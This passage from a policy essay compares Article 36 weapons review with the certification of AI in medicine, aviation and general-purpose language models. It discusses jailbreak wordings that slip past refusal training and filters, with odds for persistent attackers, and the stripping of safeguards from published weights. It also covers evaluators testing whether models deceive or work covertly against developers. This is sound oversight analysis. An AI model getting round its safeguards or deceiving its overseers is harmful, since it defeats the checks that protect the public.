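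A pre-approved plan is also less useful for handling a new attack than for adding a new scanner. The maker can describe a new scanner in advance, but retraining against an unforeseen attack may change the software's results on ordinary scans. If the authorised plan does not cover that retraining, the maker may need to file a new submission while the weakness remains. In the meantime, the FDA relies on the maker's monitoring and on the reports that makers must file when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

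### Machine learning in European aviation

Aviation regulators set some safety requirements that would take too long to prove by flying the aircraft. On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably kill most people on board must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, an applicant would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to support that rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

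For conventional software, regulators require a disciplined development process instead of this kind of test. Engineers trace the code back to written requirements and check it against them, and the process is stricter where a failure would do more harm. This gives confidence without a measured failure rate. Neural networks do not fit the process well, because nobody derives their internal numbers from a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in a conference paper that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully through conventional requirements.

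EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute. The applicant, typically the manufacturer, has to show the agency how it selected and labelled the data, how it trained and verified the model, and whether the model performs well on new and disturbed inputs. This evidence supports some confidence in the process and the measured performance, but a few thousand test flights still cannot prove a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

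EASA tested these ideas with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing neural networks to help pilots see. Their second project, in 2020–21, used a camera system that looks for other aircraft, and the project report lists guaranteeing performance among the main challenges for machine learning. Statistical theory can give an upper limit on how much worse such a system will do on new images than on its training images, but the limit holds only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions. For large networks, the limit is often too loose to be useful.

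EASA wants applicants to declare the conditions in which the system may operate. Its guidance distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component. For a camera that guides landings, the operational design domain might specify daylight, certain runway markings, a range of heights and angles, and visibility above a set distance. Evidence from those conditions does not support use in snow. If the aircraft can detect that it has left the domain, it can stop using the camera and return control to the pilot or switch to another instrument.

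Drawing the boundary is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network. A developer might specify visibility but forget low sun reflecting off a wet runway.

EASA accepts in its guidance that nobody may be able to explain a model well enough to remove all doubt about it. It expects the applicant to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as adding an independent monitor or a conventional backup, or giving the model a less critical task. If the landing camera only advised a pilot who also had a conventional landing instrument, a wrong answer would not necessarily cause a crash, and the model itself would not have to meet the one-in-a-billion target. The applicant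 would have to show that the instrument and the camera do not fail together. If the applicant could not reduce the consequences of a wrong answer enough, it would have no good case for approval.

A human pilot does not automatically count as such a safeguard. EASA's conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use on the ground. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need it if people rely on the output without that check.

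The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer rule than EASA's. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. That would exclude many neural networks from the cockpit, however well they performed in tests. EASA asks for an explanation suited to the safety and operational context.

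Most of this framework is still a proposal. The AI Act does not apply its high-risk requirements directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA published a first set of detailed specifications for comment in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each part of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) consulted until August on guidance for advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during the operation. Britain's regulator, the CAA, has drawn on EASA's earlier work for its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a set of extra requirements for certifying products that the standard rules do not fully cover.

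After approval, EASA would expect operators and manufacturers to watch for declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Airlines already report incidents to one another and to regulators, so a fault on one aircraft can lead to restrictions on every aircraft with the same software.

The declared domain has the same gap as a weapon's conditions of use, because an attack can succeed while every condition is met. A pattern painted beside a runway could mislead the landing camera in perfect daylight and at the right height. Airports can make that attack difficult by fencing their runways and inspecting them every day, but an army cannot inspect every van on an enemy's roads for such patterns.

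## Whether weapons review is a template for certifying other AI

The quarry lorry, the stroke software and the landing camera each have one job, so a regulator can assess how well each does it. Rules for one kind of product suit a general-purpose language model badly, because it can write a wedding speech, repair a payroll program or help somebody break into a water company's network. Article 36 covers any new weapon, including kinds that its drafters could not have imagined in 1977, so weapons review is an attractive model for certifying AI that has no single purpose.

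### What a civil regulator could copy

An Article 36 review starts when a state first studies a weapon, and an early start would help with AI too. Developers decide early what data a model learns from and which behaviour training rewards, and their own staff may use the model long before customers do. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. According to Apollo, such tests could not have caught the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, an alleged cyberattack involving OpenAI's models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that testing the finished model does not cover a company's monitoring and procedures, though many risks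 depend on these as much as on the model itself.

The review must also come before use. For a language model, "use" would have to include work inside the company. Otherwise, the review would begin after some of the danger had already arisen.

Weapons reviewers look mainly at what a weapon does rather than what it contains, so a regulator could ask the same questions about a small vision program and a very large language model. The regulator could also set conditions of use instead of either banning a system or allowing unrestricted release, which matters for a technology that is both useful and flawed.

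Under the ICRC's guide, a state should not rely on the seller's opinion of whether a weapon is legal. A hospital or tax office that followed the same rule when buying AI would obtain the test data and reach its own judgement. Few hospitals have the staff for this, so a public body would probably have to assess the AI for them.

### A test of effects for all AI

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) apply IHL's emphasis on effects to AI generally. They object that American policy has judged danger mainly by computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Meanwhile, Ukraine's forces were using models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A rule based on computing power would miss these models and might catch a large one that does nothing dangerous.

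They would copy Article 36's attention to effects, foreseeable use and the setting in which forces use a system. Under their definition, an AI system becomes a weapon if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either much easier. It also counts as one if it is immediately capable of these things, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring program that would need substantial retraining to find military targets falls outside the definition.

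Gupta and Reddie propose replacing a lawyer's opinion with tests of whether a system can complete dangerous tasks. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. A cyber test would measure how often and how quickly a model produces a working attack in a sealed environment, because a model can answer questions about attacks without being able to carry one out. Anyone who wanted to deploy or export an advanced capability would have to show that it does not materially increase risk.

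They do not copy the institution that carries out weapons reviews. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, public results with only narrow redactions for security, and a role for outside researchers and civil society in running the system. They also concede that developers can tune a model to pass a known test, and that a focus on national security can draw attention away from other harms to civilians.

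The definition is more useful for deciding what to examine than what to approve. Software that finds flaws in computer networks can help both attackers and defenders, so a leading model that writes code well might qualify as a weapon even if people mostly use it for beneficial work. In such cases, an Article 36 reviewer then asks whether forces can use the weapon lawfully and under what limits.

### Why the template may not fit

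The state that reviews the vehicle recogniser also wants to use it. The nearest civil equivalent is a company that certifies its own model. A ministry can separate its lawyers from its buyers, but both still answer to the same minister. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice if the buyers' wishes prevail. Few states are known to hold reviews at all, so the duty to review has not been enough to ensure that reviews happen.

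No outside body can refuse approval, and the people at risk have no part in the process. Someone who drives to work under the drone's flight path cannot see the conditions of use, submit evidence about local traffic or appeal the decision.

Supporters of the template could reasonably attribute secrecy and conflicts of interest to how states run their reviews. A legislature could address both by keeping the legal test but giving the work to an independent agency. This would not fix two problems in the test itself.

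One difference is what an army and an AI company stand to lose by taking a precaution. On Wolf's account of feasible precautions, an army may weigh danger to its troops or the loss of a target against the benefit to civilians. An AI company has no troops in danger. It risks money, delay and the loss of customers to a competitor. If a company could count a rival's progress the way an army counts an enemy's, it could excuse almost any omission, because a rival is always about to release something. Delay can also hurt people who would have benefited from the model, and a regulator should count that. But those people chose to use the model, while the water company's customers did not. The British rule in *Edwards*, which excuses an employer only if the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, gives a civil regulator a better starting point.

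The other problem is that a weapons reviewer checks the recogniser against settled rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons, but no equally settled list exists of what a general-purpose model must never do. A legislature would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A general-purpose model under review

Suppose a company has trained a language model to answer questions, write code and operate other software. It has also trained the model to refuse help with cyberattacks, and a separate filter checks the model's answers. Testers have still found wordings that get past both safeguards, and the engineers expect others to exist. Like the recogniser's makers, they know of a weakness they cannot completely remove.

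**Does the model need a review?** Article 36 would require one only once armed forces adopted the model for something like targeting. A civil law would need a different trigger. Gupta and Reddie's capability tests could provide one if testers switched off the model's safeguards, since someone may later get around them. This step of weapons review can be adapted for civil use, although companies would have to test many harmless models to find the dangerous ones.

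A reviewer can easily check whether a specific rule bans an AI model, but the answer will seldom decide the case. Most laws against hacking or poisoning forbid acts, so they rarely ban a model merely because somebody could misuse it.

**What is its normal or expected use?** The template does not work for this question. A weapons reviewer may ignore most misuse because the state trains and commands the soldiers who will use the weapon, but the company does not train or command its customers. If "expected use" means what the company intends, the review leaves out the faulty safeguards, since the company does not intend customers to get around them. If it means anything that some customer will try, the review has to cover nearly everything a person can do with text and a computer.

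A reviewer could instead plan for kinds of harm, just as a weapons reviewer can plan for painted patterns without listing each one. Negligence law already does something similar. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than the exact way it happens, so a company cannot deny that a harm was foreseeable just because an AI agent is unpredictable. The reviewer would list serious kinds of harm, such as attacks on water companies, and ask what happens when the safeguards fail. Some harms will be of a kind nobody listed. That risk is much larger for a model with open-ended uses than for a drone, and only monitoring after release can reduce it.

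The average success rate of a company's safeguards is weak evidence that they will stop a persistent attacker. Suppose they stop 999 of every 1,000 forbidden requests, and each request has the same independent chance of getting through. Someone who tries 1,000 wordings then has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company closes an account after five attempts, the chance for each account falls to about 0.5%, but a person with 200 accounts is back at 63%. Once one wording works, other people can copy it, just as an opponent who finds a pattern that fools a weapon can paint it on every van. The reviewer should therefore ask how much effort an attacker needs and how soon the company would notice.

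The reviewer should also ask how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Testers could give two groups the same sealed practice network and let only one use the model. If both groups break in equally often, an attacker who gets past the model's safeguards gains little.

**Which conditions could anyone enforce?** This depends mainly on where the model runs.

| Condition | Who could enforce it | How well it would work |
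|---|---|---|
| Close accounts after repeated forbidden requests | The company, on its own servers | Well, if opening new accounts is difficult |
| Offer security-testing functions only to verified professionals | The company, through identity checks | Fairly well, though a verified user may misuse them |
| Keep the model away from outside systems unless a customer permits access | The company and the customer, through technical limits | Well, if the limits have no gaps |
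| Forbid use for medical diagnosis | Mostly the customer, by keeping a promise | Poorly, because the company may see the text but not what the customer does with it |

All four conditions depend on the company or its customers controlling the computers that run the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove the safeguards. The reviewer should therefore decide separately whether the weights can be published, assuming that none of the conditions will hold if they are.

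A hosted model is easier to correct after approval than a recogniser deployed in drones. When someone reports a new way past the safeguards, the company can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once, whereas an army may have drones in the field that it cannot easily reach. But a model that changes often also needs frequent tests, and many changes will be larger than a trivial repair but smaller than a new product, which makes it hard to decide when the approval expires.

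On this evidence, a reviewer could reasonably approve the hosted version subject to the first three conditions and refuse to allow publication of the weights. A defence ministry could enforce such a decision by giving orders, but a civil reviewer would need a law.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, outside evaluators at the leading American companies had access under agreements with the companies, not under any such law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic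 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove confidential information from them. The first results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not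 discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions.

METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outsiders almost never learn of such disagreements in weapons reviews.

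OpenAI has made narrower arrangements with more groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

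The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because some of the danger arises before a model is released. Members of the board committee will learn what Transluce found in those models, but the public will not. Similarly, weapons reviewers share their findings with officials but not with the people at risk.

Apollo Research has a longer assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

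Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms are still better than those of July 2025, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had the final say over which outside results appeared in its system cards, its reports on new models.

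### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

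The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

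Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because of the order of the dates, a company could also meet both deadlines and still leave its auditor without a minimum standard to audit against for the first month. In a weapons review, the reviewer must decide before the state uses the weapon, however long the review takes. The accord's published dates don't tie the auditor's work to any such event, so a company could hire an auditor on time and release several models before the first findings.

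### What has to come from somewhere else

Three features of weapons review transfer well to other AI. A company can arrange staged review by giving evaluators access during training, write down conditions of use for each version of a model, and record each unresolved weakness with the safeguard that covers it. All three need little more than good records and someone with the authority to read them, and parts of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI already resemble staged review. Weapons review helps much less with independence, publicity, the power to refuse, and remedies.

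Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers METR too close to Anthropic, because some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. Money is less of a concern, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that its judgement is independent, but it still depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic could end. Bank supervisors get their authority from law, and AI evaluators would need the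 same to be equally secure.

Public disclosure also needs a legal basis, because otherwise the company with the most to lose from it decides first what to redact. The current agreements let evaluators explain how redactions limited their conclusions, which is a useful minimum. A law could require that explanation and let an official with access to the full report settle disputes over what is confidential.

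As for the power to refuse, OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its deployment decisions. The safety committee of OpenAI's board is a stronger check. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), it twice formally requested delays to models, and one of its members, Zico Kolter, said it had met no resistance. Like a weapons reviewer, the committee can be effective but belongs to the organisation that wants the product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new evaluations may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The FDA is a better precedent because it can keep many medical devices off the market until it is satisfied.

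Remedies have to come from the courts or a regulator. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued the OpenAI Foundation. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of making misleading statements about safety. The court has not yet ruled on these claims, but the case at least lets a public authority challenge the company's judgement. A family whose van the recogniser destroyed has no procedure under Article 36 or Article 57 for challenging the approval.

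### What weapons review could borrow

A ministry could improve how it writes its approvals by following Apollo's principles, under which the developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. "The recogniser is robust" is too vague for this. Testers can, however, try to disprove a claim that no drone will attack a vehicle on a certain road unless an operator has identified the vehicle from a clear picture.

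A ministry could also set its pass marks before the trials, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. It could set one for ordinary civilian vans and another for vans that testers have painted to deceive the system.

A defence ministry could open a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, as the makers of many connected medical devices must. A university team that discovered a dangerous pattern could then warn the ministry before publishing. Allied states that buy the same software could share reports of mistaken identifications, as airlines share incident reports.

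Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder, but Transluce's agreement shows one way to manage it. A ministry could bring in testers with security clearance and give their complete findings to a committee of cleared legislators. The testers could state publicly whether they got the access they requested and whether any refusal weakened their conclusions, without revealing which painted patterns would fool the weapon.
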